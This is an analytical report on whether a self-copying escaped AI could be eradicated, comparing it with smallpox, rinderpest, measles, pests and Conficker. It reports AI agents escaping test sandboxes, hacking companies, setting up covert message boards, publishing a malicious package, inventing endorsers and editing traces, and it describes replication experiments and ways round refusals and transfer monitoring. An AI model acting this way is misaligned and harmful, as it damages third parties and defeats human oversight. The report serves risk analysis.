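# Eradicating self-propagating threats: what botnets, worms, diseases and invasive species show about removing escaped AI

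## What eradication means, and why the question is asked of AI

Smallpox last spread naturally in October 1977, in Somalia. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated, and governments could stop vaccinating against it. Conficker, a program that spreads by itself between computers running Windows, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier for the flaw Conficker exploits, but the program still infects machines today.

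Both are replicators, which means they make copies of themselves that can also make copies. Rats are replicators too, and an AI model with access to its own files and to other computers would be one. A replicator needs a host, which is the body, place or machine where it lives and reproduces. Smallpox had only human hosts. The host for rats may be an island, and the host for Conficker is an unpatched Windows computer.

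Eradication is the permanent reduction of a replicator to zero over the whole area in question, so that the campaign against it can stop. That area is the world for a disease, but may be a single island for rats. Elimination is reduction to zero in one region while the replicator survives elsewhere, so the effort to keep it out has to continue. The Americas have had no wild polio since 1991 but still vaccinate, because the virus circulates on other continents. Suppression is continual effort to hold the replicator's numbers at a tolerable level without expecting to remove it, as a city does with its rats.

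Unlike other kinds of mess, replicators can grow back after an incomplete removal. A crew that removes 99 percent of an island's rats leaves a breeding population that may fill the island again after some years, whereas the last 1 percent of an oil spill does not multiply. Survivors tend to be in places the campaign does not reach. A set of hosts in such places from which the agent can spread again is called a reservoir. Some copies may also be dormant, meaning they are inactive but can become active, such as a seed in the soil, a virus sample in a freezer or a file on a disk.

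A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without a person's help. It finds a machine with a flaw it can use and sends a copy of itself there, and the copy does the same. Worms are usually small, often smaller than a digital photograph.

A botnet is a network of infected machines that an operator controls through a command server. The operator might use them to send spam or flood a website with traffic. A worm can build a botnet, as Conficker did, but operators also build them by other means, such as infected e-mail attachments. Defenders who seize the command server cut the operator off, but the machines stay infected.

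An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the file, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. To act on a computer, a model also needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results. A model with a harness that lets it carry out long tasks by itself is called an agent.

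### The question

In this report, a self-copying AI population means copies of a model that run on machines without the owners' authorisation and can set up more copies on other machines. If such a population existed, could people remove all of it permanently?

For an escaped AI, "all of it" has to include stored weights as well as running copies, at least any weights that someone could use to restart the AI outside the rightful holder's control. Eradication would then have to cover every computer and storage device in the world. A company or a country could instead aim for elimination, which means clearing its own networks and keeping them clear. Or defenders could settle for suppression, which means keeping the number of running copies low, much as they now do with ordinary malware. Eradication is awkward even to define for an open-weight model, because the file is lawfully stored on many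 disks before anything goes wrong.

Whether escaped AI can be eradicated is a separate question from whether an AI would try to escape. A person could release a self-copying model on purpose, and removing it would be much the same job. It is also separate from how much harm the population would do, since one copy might do great damage in a day and then disappear, while thousands might persist for years as a nuisance. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a related point from a September 2025 preprint, that an AI's danger depends less on its ability to copy itself than on its objectives, its persistence and the tools and networks it can use.

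### Two expectations

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published an experiment in which models copied themselves, on instruction, across a network of test machines. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that before long nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world. Shutting down every copy would involve thousands of owners under many governments, and most of the owners would not know that their machines held one.

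Outside experts were less impressed. Frank Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade had planted the weaknesses that its models found, and a company network with even a medium level of monitoring might have stopped the models. O'Reilly also pointed out that an intruder is easy to notice if it sends 100 gigabytes across a company's network each time it takes over a new machine.

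Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, made the same objection to Live Science, adding that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. He worried more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called Palisade's system "a worm with a planner attached".

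Ladish describes a world in which the copies are already on thousands of machines, and says that nobody could then remove them. O'Reilly and Watkins say that defenders would notice long before that, or that the copies could not run. Both sides could be right, because they are answering slightly different questions. Much of the disagreement then depends on how many copies exist when somebody notices, and how much unguarded hardware they can find before then.

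### The break-outs of 2026

Evidence from real networks came two months later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during tests of hacking ability in July 2026, the company's agents got out of an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, and took credentials and some private data. They did this to complete their test tasks, which were very hard and in some cases may have had no solution. Many of the agents were trying to satisfy a grading program whose rules they had misjudged.

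The agents also found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, and they used it to share discoveries and divide up work. In early July, staff erased the messages when they rebuilt the server for unrelated reasons, but by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board using a different method. An internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the alert that led OpenAI to stop it did not come until July 19.

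OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The review had missed a set of transcripts, and in September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

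Anthropic was most concerned by the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's main public software repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it before the repository's own security systems removed it. In July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

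The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so nothing had escaped from a sealed environment.

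Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that case, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such events, adds three intrusions by Google's Gemini in May. Gemini stopped each time once it had identified the company as real. Google knew of these intrusions by July and confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

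No developer reported that a model copied its own weights in any of these incidents. Anthropic explicitly rules it out for its first three cases, and its September assessment describes all four as the work of single instances that kept to their assigned exercise. OpenAI's account lists credentials, private data and test material among the things its agents took, but no model weights. This is less surprising because, in such tests, a separate virtual computer carries out the actions a model chooses, so an agent can reach far into other people's systems while its weights stay where they were. The developer can then end the incident from its own side, which nobody could do with a self-copying population. AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

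Even with the switch, OpenAI needed more than one pass to stop every copy. Its technical report says that by July 23 staff had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down and the weights were locked away. On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been drawing little traffic. This is a small example, but the task was about as easy as it could be, because OpenAI was searching its own premises for its own models and none was known to be hiding.

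The incidents weaken the sceptics' reply to Ladish about soft targets, because real targets turned out to be soft as well. Claude got into company systems through basic faults such as weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its July report had not noticed. The sceptics' reply about noise still stands, and AISI's experience gives it some support, because unusual data transfers set off the alarm there. None of the agents tried to move anything the size of a large model's weights, so the incidents don't show whether one could do it undetected.

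In a passage that Willison quotes, Matthew Green observes that the notes agents left on the message boards in OpenAI's systems changed what other agents did. If such notes were put into e-mail or shared documents that many people's AI assistants read, they would have the ingredients of a worm. The replicator would be a piece of text, perhaps a few lines long, and its hosts would be authorised models, so the objection about 100 gigabytes would not apply. But the companies that own the models could still filter their inputs or switch them off, which makes this a different removal problem from a population that carries its own weights.

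### Evidence from other replicators

There is no public record of a self-copying AI population loose on the internet, and so no record of anyone trying to remove one. Experiments can show whether models can copy themselves, and the incidents of 2026 show what agents do when they reach real systems, but neither provides much evidence about removal. That evidence comes from campaigns against diseases, pests, weeds, computer worms and botnets, which also copy themselves.

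People on both sides already argue from these cases. The Cognitive Revolution titled its interview with Ladish about self-replication and ecology *All Compute Is Food*, where "compute" means the processors that a model runs on. O'Reilly played down the Palisade result by remarking that malware has been copying itself for decades. That is reassuring about whether self-copying software is new, but much less so about whether it can be removed, since Conficker has been around for most of two decades.

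Some lessons from other eradication campaigns should carry over to AI. Any population shrinks only while its members disappear faster than new ones arrive. Any campaign has to reach the hosts that are hardest to reach, and eventually has to decide that a search which finds nothing means there is nothing left. These problems have defeated well-funded programmes against other threats.

These cases can mislead because they differ from AI in ways that may decide the outcome. Someone who picks smallpox as the model will conclude that eradication takes money and persistence, while someone who picks Conficker will conclude that it is hopeless. Smallpox was an unusually good target. It had no animal host, its victims had visible symptoms, and a cheap vaccine protected against it for years. Health officials chose to attack it largely for these reasons. Eradication has succeeded partly because people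 chose targets that looked feasible beforehand.

Some of these differences would make escaped AI easier to eradicate, and others would make it harder. A large model needs expensive hardware, which a rat or a small worm does not, and that should make its hosts fewer and easier to find. But a weights file can sit on a disk for decades without decaying. The largest difference may be that the smallpox virus, though it could mutate, could not find out that anyone was trying to destroy it. OpenAI's agents replaced a lost message board within days, using another method, and when someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Defenders would also have capable AI systems, which no smallpox team had, and the biological record contains nothing like a contest between such systems and an escaped AI.

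## The conditions for eradication: removing faster than the agent reproduces

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections or copies that each existing one produces. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, but if R is 0.5, 100 cases lead to 50, then 25, and the outbreak dies out. An eradication campaign has to bring R below 1 everywhere the agent is present and keep it there until the last case or copy is gone.

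A vaccine lowers the number of new cases each case produces by making hosts immune. Suppose that number is R when nobody is immune, and a share p of the population then becomes immune. An infectious person still meets as many people as before, but only the share 1 − p can catch the disease, so each case now produces R × (1 − p) new ones. That is less than one when p is greater than 1 − 1/R. *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* explains that, at this threshold, the number of cases stays level because all but one of the R people a patient would have infected are immune.

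Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, reviewed estimates of R for smallpox. Records of outbreaks in Europe and the United States suggest an R of about 3.5 to 6, so a campaign would have to protect 71 to 83 percent of people. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about existing immunity. One analysis of a 1967 outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria, treated everyone as susceptible and estimated R at 1.1, in which case protecting a tenth of the city would have been enough. A later analysis allowed for people who were already immune and estimated R at 6.9, which requires protecting about 86 percent.

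For an escaped AI, R would be the average number of working copies that one copy sets up on other machines before it stops running. Nobody knows that number. If it were 6, defenders would have to protect 83 percent of the machines that could run the model.

### Removal against growth

R does not measure how quickly copies reproduce. A copy that makes two more in a day and a copy that makes two more in a year both have an R of 2. A more useful comparison for a campaign that hunts down existing copies is between the share it removes each day and the population's daily growth rate.

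If nobody interferes, an AI population that doubles every three days grows by a factor of 1.26 a day, because 1.26³ is about 2. The three-day figure is only an illustration, since experiments have measured AI replication on test networks and not in the wild. If defenders remove a share r of the copies each day, the daily growth factor becomes 1.26 × (1 − r). The population shrinks only if r is greater than 1 − 1/1.26, or about 20.6 percent. This threshold is the vaccination formula with the daily growth factor before removals in place of R.

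If a population of 10,000 copies doubles every three days and defenders remove 30 percent a day, it shrinks by 12 percent a day and falls below one copy in about 73 days. At 25 percent, this takes about 163 days. At 20 percent, defenders remove 2,000 copies on the first day, but the population still grows by just under 1 percent a day and the campaign never ends. The removal rate needed depends on how fast the population doubles. If it doubled every day, defenders would have to remove more than half of it daily. If it doubled every 30 days, a little over 2 percent a day would be enough.

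The same calculation works for animals, with years in place of days. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) cites an annual increase of 86 percent for feral pigs after a cull and 20 percent for feral horses. Hunters would have to kill more than 46 percent of the pigs and 17 percent of the horses every year to reduce their numbers.

Removal usually gets harder as numbers fall, but all these figures assume that it stays equally easy. Hunters took 12 years to clear the goats from Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of about 29 square kilometres. The last five goats cost $10,000 each, and finding the last one took 1,000 days of hunting. Survivors of each year's cull had learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat because the vegetation was recovering, and their birth rate doubled. Hunters then had to kill twice as large a share of the goats each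 year to keep the population falling.

Eradication can still succeed when the cost per goat rises. A team that searches a whole island equally thoroughly every month removes, on average, the same share of the remaining goats, even when that share is less than one goat a month. The share falls when the goats that are easiest to catch go first, when survivors learn to avoid the hunters, or when funders lose interest.

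Software scanners have a version of this problem. A scan that covers every machine equally well could remove 30 percent of the copies every day, but repeating a scan won't find copies on machines it doesn't cover. In the example above, removing 30 percent a day reduces 10,000 copies to 100 in about 37 days, which looks like near-total success. If the remaining copies are hard to reach and daily removal falls to 20 percent, their number starts to rise again.

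### Two lists of conditions

In March 1997 a workshop in Berlin, the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases, tried to set out what makes a disease eradicable. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, summarises its three main indicators:

- An effective intervention can interrupt transmission.
- Practical diagnostic tools can detect any level of infection that could lead to transmission, and laboratories everywhere can use them.
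- The agent needs humans to complete its life cycle. It has no other vertebrate reservoir and does not multiply in the environment.

Eradication also requires political commitment and money. The workshop distinguished eradication from extinction, in which the agent no longer exists even in laboratories. Smallpox has been eradicated but is not extinct, because laboratories still hold the virus.

Earlier failures fit the list fairly well. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) describes two of them. A hookworm campaign begun in 1907 used a treatment that did not cure people, and a yellow fever campaign begun in 1915 could not reach the virus in monkeys. These cases are a weak test of the list, though, because the workshop already knew about them.

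Bomford and O'Brien developed their criteria in the 1990s for animals such as goats, rabbits and foxes. They consider three essential:

- Removal exceeds the rate of increase at every population density.
- No animals arrive from outside.
- Every animal that can reproduce is at risk from the methods in use.

Three more conditions determine whether eradication is better than continual control. The animals must be detectable at low density, the benefits must justify the cost, and the social and political setting must be suitable.

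The pest list is stricter about movement because pests can return after they have been eradicated. California's authorities have eradicated the oriental fruit fly 15 times. Bomford and O'Brien also report a comparison by the ecologist Michael Usher of three mammals that had escaped into the British countryside. Campaigns removed muskrats and coypus, which breed fast but spread slowly. A campaign against mink, which breed more slowly, failed because they travel much farther. These three cases suggest, but don't prove, that a short doubling time may be less of an obstacle if the population stays in one place. An AI that copied itself quickly but could reach only one company's machines would be more like the muskrat than the mink.

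### How smallpox and rinderpest met the conditions

The World Health Organization (WHO) first tried to eradicate smallpox by vaccinating nearly everyone. Its early target was 80 percent of a population, close to what the threshold formula requires. According to *Herd immunity*, India had reached that target by 1973 but still had 88,114 cases that year. In Abakaliki, a sample survey found that a careful campaign had effectively vaccinated 88 percent of the city, but an outbreak of 33 cases followed soon afterwards, in 1967.

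An R below one allows some short outbreaks, so 33 cases do not disprove the formula. But the formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Smallpox spread mostly within households, and a city can be above the threshold on average while some households have no protection.

A vaccine shortage led to a better method, which became known as ring vaccination. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, recounts how William Foege, who led the work in Eastern Nigeria, faced an epidemic in early 1967 before his main vaccine supply had arrived. He asked a network of friends and missionaries to vaccinate people close to each patient with the little vaccine they had, and the outbreak quickly ended.

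Clinics in Nigeria were reporting only about 5 percent of smallpox cases, so teams took pictures of the disease to markets and schools and asked who had seen it. They isolated each patient, usually at home, and vaccinated every contact, sometimes staying overnight to reach people who had been away at market. Then they watched the contacts for early symptoms and vaccinated the contacts' own contacts, in case the first round of vaccination had missed anyone.

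Several features of the disease made this possible. Anyone could recognise the rash. Most patients infected only people who had spent a long time close to them, so contacts were easy to trace. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease.

Timing also helped. Nishiura and colleagues estimate that only about 24 percent of transmission took place before the rash appeared. If R is 6, perfectly isolating every patient as soon as the rash appears would reduce it to about 1.4, and vaccination would then have to protect only 30 percent of people instead of 83 percent.

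Eastern Nigeria stopped smallpox transmission in five months after vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people, or about 6 percent. That figure probably slightly overstates the effect of ring vaccination, because teams always isolated patients too, and researchers usually cannot separate the effect of the rings from that of earlier vaccinations. Even so, all of West and Central Africa was free of smallpox more than 18 months ahead of schedule.

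In 2002 Edward Kaplan and colleagues modelled a smallpox attack and found that mass vaccination worked better than ring vaccination. Lane objects that the model assumes that half of contacts are never found and that patients spread the virus before they have symptoms, neither of which matches experience with smallpox. The objection is fair for smallpox, but an escaped AI might well spread before anyone noticed it, and many of the machines it had contacted might never be found. Kaplan's assumptions could therefore suit an escaped AI better than Lane's.

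Rinderpest, a viral disease that often killed whole herds of cattle, took much longer to eradicate. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* dates the first major coordinated programme to 1961, in 15 African countries, and eradication came 50 years later. Annual mass vaccination cleared the disease from most countries but failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination* attributes this failure to the movements of herders and a lack of government resources.

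The vaccine was also hard to deliver because it had to stay cold. In the 1980s Jeffrey Mariner, a veterinary epidemiologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues found a way to freeze-dry it so that it lasted 30 days without refrigeration. Tufts Now's *15 Years After the Eradication of Rinderpest, Lessons Still Ring True* (2026) reports that this alone did not get the vaccine to remote herds. So researchers trained people in remote communities to vaccinate the animals, relied on their knowledge to decide where and when to vaccinate, and had them watch for new cases. Campaigns in the remaining countries then concentrated on communities known to be infected and finished within a few years.

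*Herd immunity* calls rinderpest the only disease that people have eradicated by building enough immunity in the whole population. That seems right for most of the countries, but the last ones needed the kind of targeting that had worked for smallpox.

### Why measles remains

Measles also has an effective and affordable vaccine, first licensed in 1963. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* (Winter and Moss, 2024) reports that most experts think measles meets the Dahlem conditions, except perhaps for broad political commitment. Yet nearly 10 million people caught it in 2025.

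The largest difference is in R, which is often put at 12 to 18 for measles, making the threshold 92 to 95 percent. Xinhua's *Why is measles making a global comeback?* (2026) reports that, by WHO's figures for 2025, 84 percent of children had a first dose and 77 percent had the recommended second one. Coverage of 84 percent would have been just enough for smallpox with an R of 6. With measles, if every first dose worked and nobody else was immune, each case would still lead to about two or three more.

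Averages also hide clusters of unvaccinated people. In the Netherlands in 1999, national coverage was 96 percent, above the threshold, but five cases in one small school started an outbreak that reached 2,961 cases.

Ring vaccination does little against a disease like measles. In West Africa the same teams worked on measles and smallpox, and Lane reports that measles spread in markets and schools along chains that were hard to trace. The measles vaccine also needed careful refrigeration, and it still works less well in young infants.

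Vaccination has suppressed measles very well but has not eradicated it. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) estimates that measles killed 72,000 people in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2000. Elimination is harder to sustain while the virus circulates elsewhere. Canada lost its measles-free status in 2025, and the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs in November 2026. Klepac and colleagues describe how success can lead to the next outbreak, because unprotected people accumulate unnoticed while cases are rare, and the virus spreads quickly when it returns.

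### The conditions applied to self-copying AI

The table applies both lists to removing a self-copying AI from the whole world. It combines overlapping conditions and splits the Dahlem condition about reservoirs in two.

| Condition | List | Status for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effective intervention interrupts spread | Dahlem | Unmet | A patch closes one flaw. No known measure protects a machine against every way in. |
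| Searchers can detect the agent, even when it is rare | Both | Unknown | Large data transfers stand out on a well-watched network, but nobody has tried to find a few copies among the world's computers. |
| The agent does not multiply outside its hosts | Dahlem | Met | A weights file does nothing until something runs it on suitable hardware. |
| There is no reservoir beyond the campaign's reach | Dahlem | Unmet | Nobody maintains some machines, and some owners or governments would refuse access. |
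| Removal exceeds growth at every population size | Bomford and O'Brien | Unknown | There is no public record of such a population, so both rates are guesses. |
| Nothing arrives from outside | Bomford and O'Brien | Unmet for open-weight models, unknown for others | Anyone can download an open-weight model and release it again. A closed model could return from a stolen file. |
| Every copy that could reproduce is at risk | Bomford and O'Brien | Unmet | A search over the network cannot reach a file on an unplugged disk. |
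| The benefits justify the cost | Bomford and O'Brien | Unknown | This depends on how much harm the copies do and how well suppression would work. |
| There is enough political and public support | Both | Unknown | No campaign has yet asked owners around the world to let outsiders inspect their machines. |

Bomford and O'Brien argue that an eradication campaign will fail unless it meets all three of their essential conditions. A campaign against an open-weight model that escaped today would not meet two of them. For a closed model, the chance of eradication depends more on whether anyone has a hidden copy, and investigators might not be able to find that out.

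Experience with diseases gives some reason to treat these verdicts as provisional. Dowdle points out that a disease can move from one category to the other when researchers find a new tool, and that a reservoir need not prevent eradication if the campaign can treat it. For example, vaccination removed rabies from foxes in western Europe, although many people had thought that clearing a disease from wild animals was impossible.

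Elimination from a single company's network could meet most of the conditions, because the company can inspect all of its own machines. The lasting expense is keeping the threat from getting back in, as rangers found with foxes at Yathong, a nature reserve in Australia. Clearing the reserve by poison baiting cost about $18,000, and baiting around the edge to keep new foxes out then cost about $16,000 a year.

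### What would count as a vaccine

The smallpox and rinderpest vaccines were unusual in that one dose gave long-lasting protection against every strain and could be given before the virus arrived. *Eradicating the Scourge of Peste Des Petits Ruminants from the World* lists these among the factors that favoured both campaigns. It also lists that neither virus survived long in the environment or persisted in recovered hosts. A stored weights file can persist, so a vaccine against AI would have to keep working for as long as the file existed.

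A software patch is the obvious equivalent of a vaccine. Owners can install it in advance, and it permanently protects a machine against the flaw it repairs. Patching works well against a worm like the early form of Conficker, but much less well against an AI agent that can look for another way in, such as the weak passwords that Claude used. It also leaves clusters of unprotected machines, just as vaccination left clusters of unprotected people in the Netherlands.

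A hardware lock might come closer. A chip could, for instance, be designed to run large models only if they have an approved digital signature. This would stop an escaped model however it reached the machine, much as the smallpox vaccine worked against every strain. If R were 6, locks on more than 83 percent of suitable machines would bring it below 1, provided the AI spread at random. But an AI could pick out the unlocked machines, and chips already in use would remain unlocked until their owners replaced them. The lock would also have to withstand attacks by the model.

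A detector is closer to the smallpox search teams than to the vaccine, because it does not protect a machine. It helps by reducing the number of copies that each infected machine can send out. Smallpox vaccination also made infected people less likely to spread the disease. In a study of Indian households that Nishiura and colleagues analyse, vaccination cut a person's chance of catching smallpox from an unvaccinated patient by 69 percent. Vaccinated patients were 67 percent less likely to infect an unvaccinated contact. When both people were vaccinated, the risk fell by 92 percent.

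Defences on computers could combine in the same way. If patches blocked 70 percent of attempts to get into a machine, and monitoring blocked 70 percent of attempts to send a copy out, only 9 percent of attempts would succeed, enough to stop a population with an R as high as 11. This assumes that the two defences fail independently, which they probably would not, because an owner who neglects patches is also likely to neglect monitoring.

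Detection also has to come early enough to prevent most transmission. The smallpox rash appeared before most transmission had taken place. A large transfer of weights is conspicuous too, but the transfer is itself the transmission, so the new copy may be running elsewhere by the time someone investigates the alarm. Network records could still show where the copy went, much as interviews led Foege's teams to a patient's contacts, but only if the records have not been altered. In AISI's test, an agent edited the traces of its earlier activity.

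## What hardware a self-copying AI needs, and whether that makes it easier to remove

Locked chips and alarms for large transfers would be much easier to arrange if few machines could run the escaped model. A worm may take up 100 kilobytes and run unnoticed on almost any computer with the right flaw. One of the models that agents copied in Palisade's experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, over a million times as much. It needed two data-centre processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

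This suggests AI should be easier to remove than ordinary malware. A large model has few possible hosts, so defenders know where to look. Each new copy requires a long transfer, which shows up in network records. A running copy uses processor time and electricity that somebody pays for, so the owner of a hijacked machine may notice it. If the copy runs on a rented machine, the hosting company can close the account. All this should keep the reproduction number low and the daily removal rate high.

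The argument is strong for the largest models, which are thousands of times the size of the smallest, and much weaker for small ones.

### Memory, speed and copying time

The numbers in a weights file are the model's parameters. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, but people with modest hardware round them to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters according to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026), and would take up 372 gigabytes. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but some have more than 5 trillion parameters according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), and would take up more than 2.5 terabytes at 4 bits.

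Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own fast memory. The table shows how many machines of each kind it would take to hold the three models at 4 bits per parameter, and how long one copy would take to send.

| | 26 billion parameters (13 GB) | 744 billion (372 GB) | 5 trillion (2,500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes with 4 GB of memory | 4 | 93 | 625 |
| Gaming GPUs with 32 GB | 1 | 12 | 79 |
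| Data-centre GPUs with 80 GB | 1 | 5 | 32 |
| Servers with eight data-centre GPUs | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sending time at 20 megabits a second (a modest home connection) | 1.4 hours | 41 hours | 12 days |
| Sending time at 1,000 megabits a second | 2 minutes | 50 minutes | 5.6 hours |

These numbers are minimums, because a machine also needs memory for its operating system and for the text the model is working on. Anthropic's researchers used 15 TV boxes to run a 26-billion-parameter model.

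The memory also has to be fast. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the machine must read from memory every parameter the model uses. If those parameters take up 13 gigabytes, ordinary computer memory that delivers 50 gigabytes a second limits the model to about four tokens a second. A good gaming GPU, whose memory delivers over 1,000 gigabytes a second, raises the limit to more than 75.

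Some newer models need less computation because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Google's Gemma 4 has a version with 26 billion parameters that uses about 4 billion at a time. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running this version on an old storage server that cost under $300 and had no GPU. The model wrote about five tokens a second, which is roughly reading speed, and took in text at about 16 tokens a second. At those speeds, an agent would need 52 minutes to read 50,000 tokens of files and logs, and another 16 minutes to write 5,000 tokens of commands and notes. That delay would frustrate a person waiting for a response, but it matters less for a program that can run unattended all night.

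Even smaller machines can run some models. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters, stored in a 768-megabyte file, on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A machine is a useful host only if the model it can run is good enough to find the next machine and set up a copy there.

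### Copying between GPU servers

Early tests measured the skills needed for self-copying separately. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, which has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them there for a long time. They tested five leading models and found that none was yet a credible threat, although the models had many of the skills and were improving quickly. AISI, which published the work, wanted to detect these abilities early because replication might be especially difficult to reverse.

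Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report more than 1,000 runs of Palisade's May 2026 experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In most of them, an agent ran in one isolated environment on a GPU server, and a web application with one planted weakness ran in another. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second environment and set up a working model there, together with its harness. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

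The Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs where the model refused the task.

| Model doing the copying | Runs | Took control of the target | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
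| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so in 33 percent of runs.

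The rise from 6 to 81 percent came almost entirely from what the models did after breaking in. All three versions of Opus took over the target nearly every time, but Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually moved them but could not get the model to answer. In 2025, then, a model's size and the difficulty of running it were an obstacle even after a successful break-in, and nine months of progress removed most of that obstacle for the best model. The experiment did not test whether an agent would find suitable hardware, because every target already had enough.

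Refusals are a weak defence against self-copying. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate was 19 percent with those runs excluded and 7 percent with them counted as failures. But Air and colleagues could often get round the refusals by describing the task differently, and anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one data-centre GPU. They gave a single prompt to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first machine. It broke into the second machine and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

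That is about 54 minutes per step. If copies doubled every hour, one would become more than 16 million in a day, but the supply of vulnerable GPU servers would run out first. Few servers on the open internet have a suitable GPU, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their experiment didn't test this because the prompt named the target. The chain therefore shows how fast a model can copy itself once someone has supplied the machines, but gives little idea of the doubling time in the wild.

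The targets were easy in other ways. Each had one simple weakness, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where a real application would rarely keep them. O'Reilly's objection about poorly defended test environments is correct, and Air and colleagues list most of the same limitations. The break-ins of July 2026 showed that some real companies are nearly as poorly defended, but none of the agents involved had to find a machine with spare GPUs and install a model on it.

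O'Reilly also expected large transfers to give an intruder away. In the experiment, the agents moved the 119 gigabytes by several methods. They sometimes downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead, which could look like an ordinary visit to a popular site to someone monitoring the network. A transfer of that size would be conspicuous in an accountant's office, but such an office has no data-centre GPUs, and companies that do have them move large models all the time.

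Air and colleagues add that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant, while making a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. Defenders would probably detect a self-copying AI sooner than this median suggests, because it covers intruders of every kind, including those who quietly read e-mail, and few of them tie up a GPU that its owner wants to use.

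### Copying onto cheap devices

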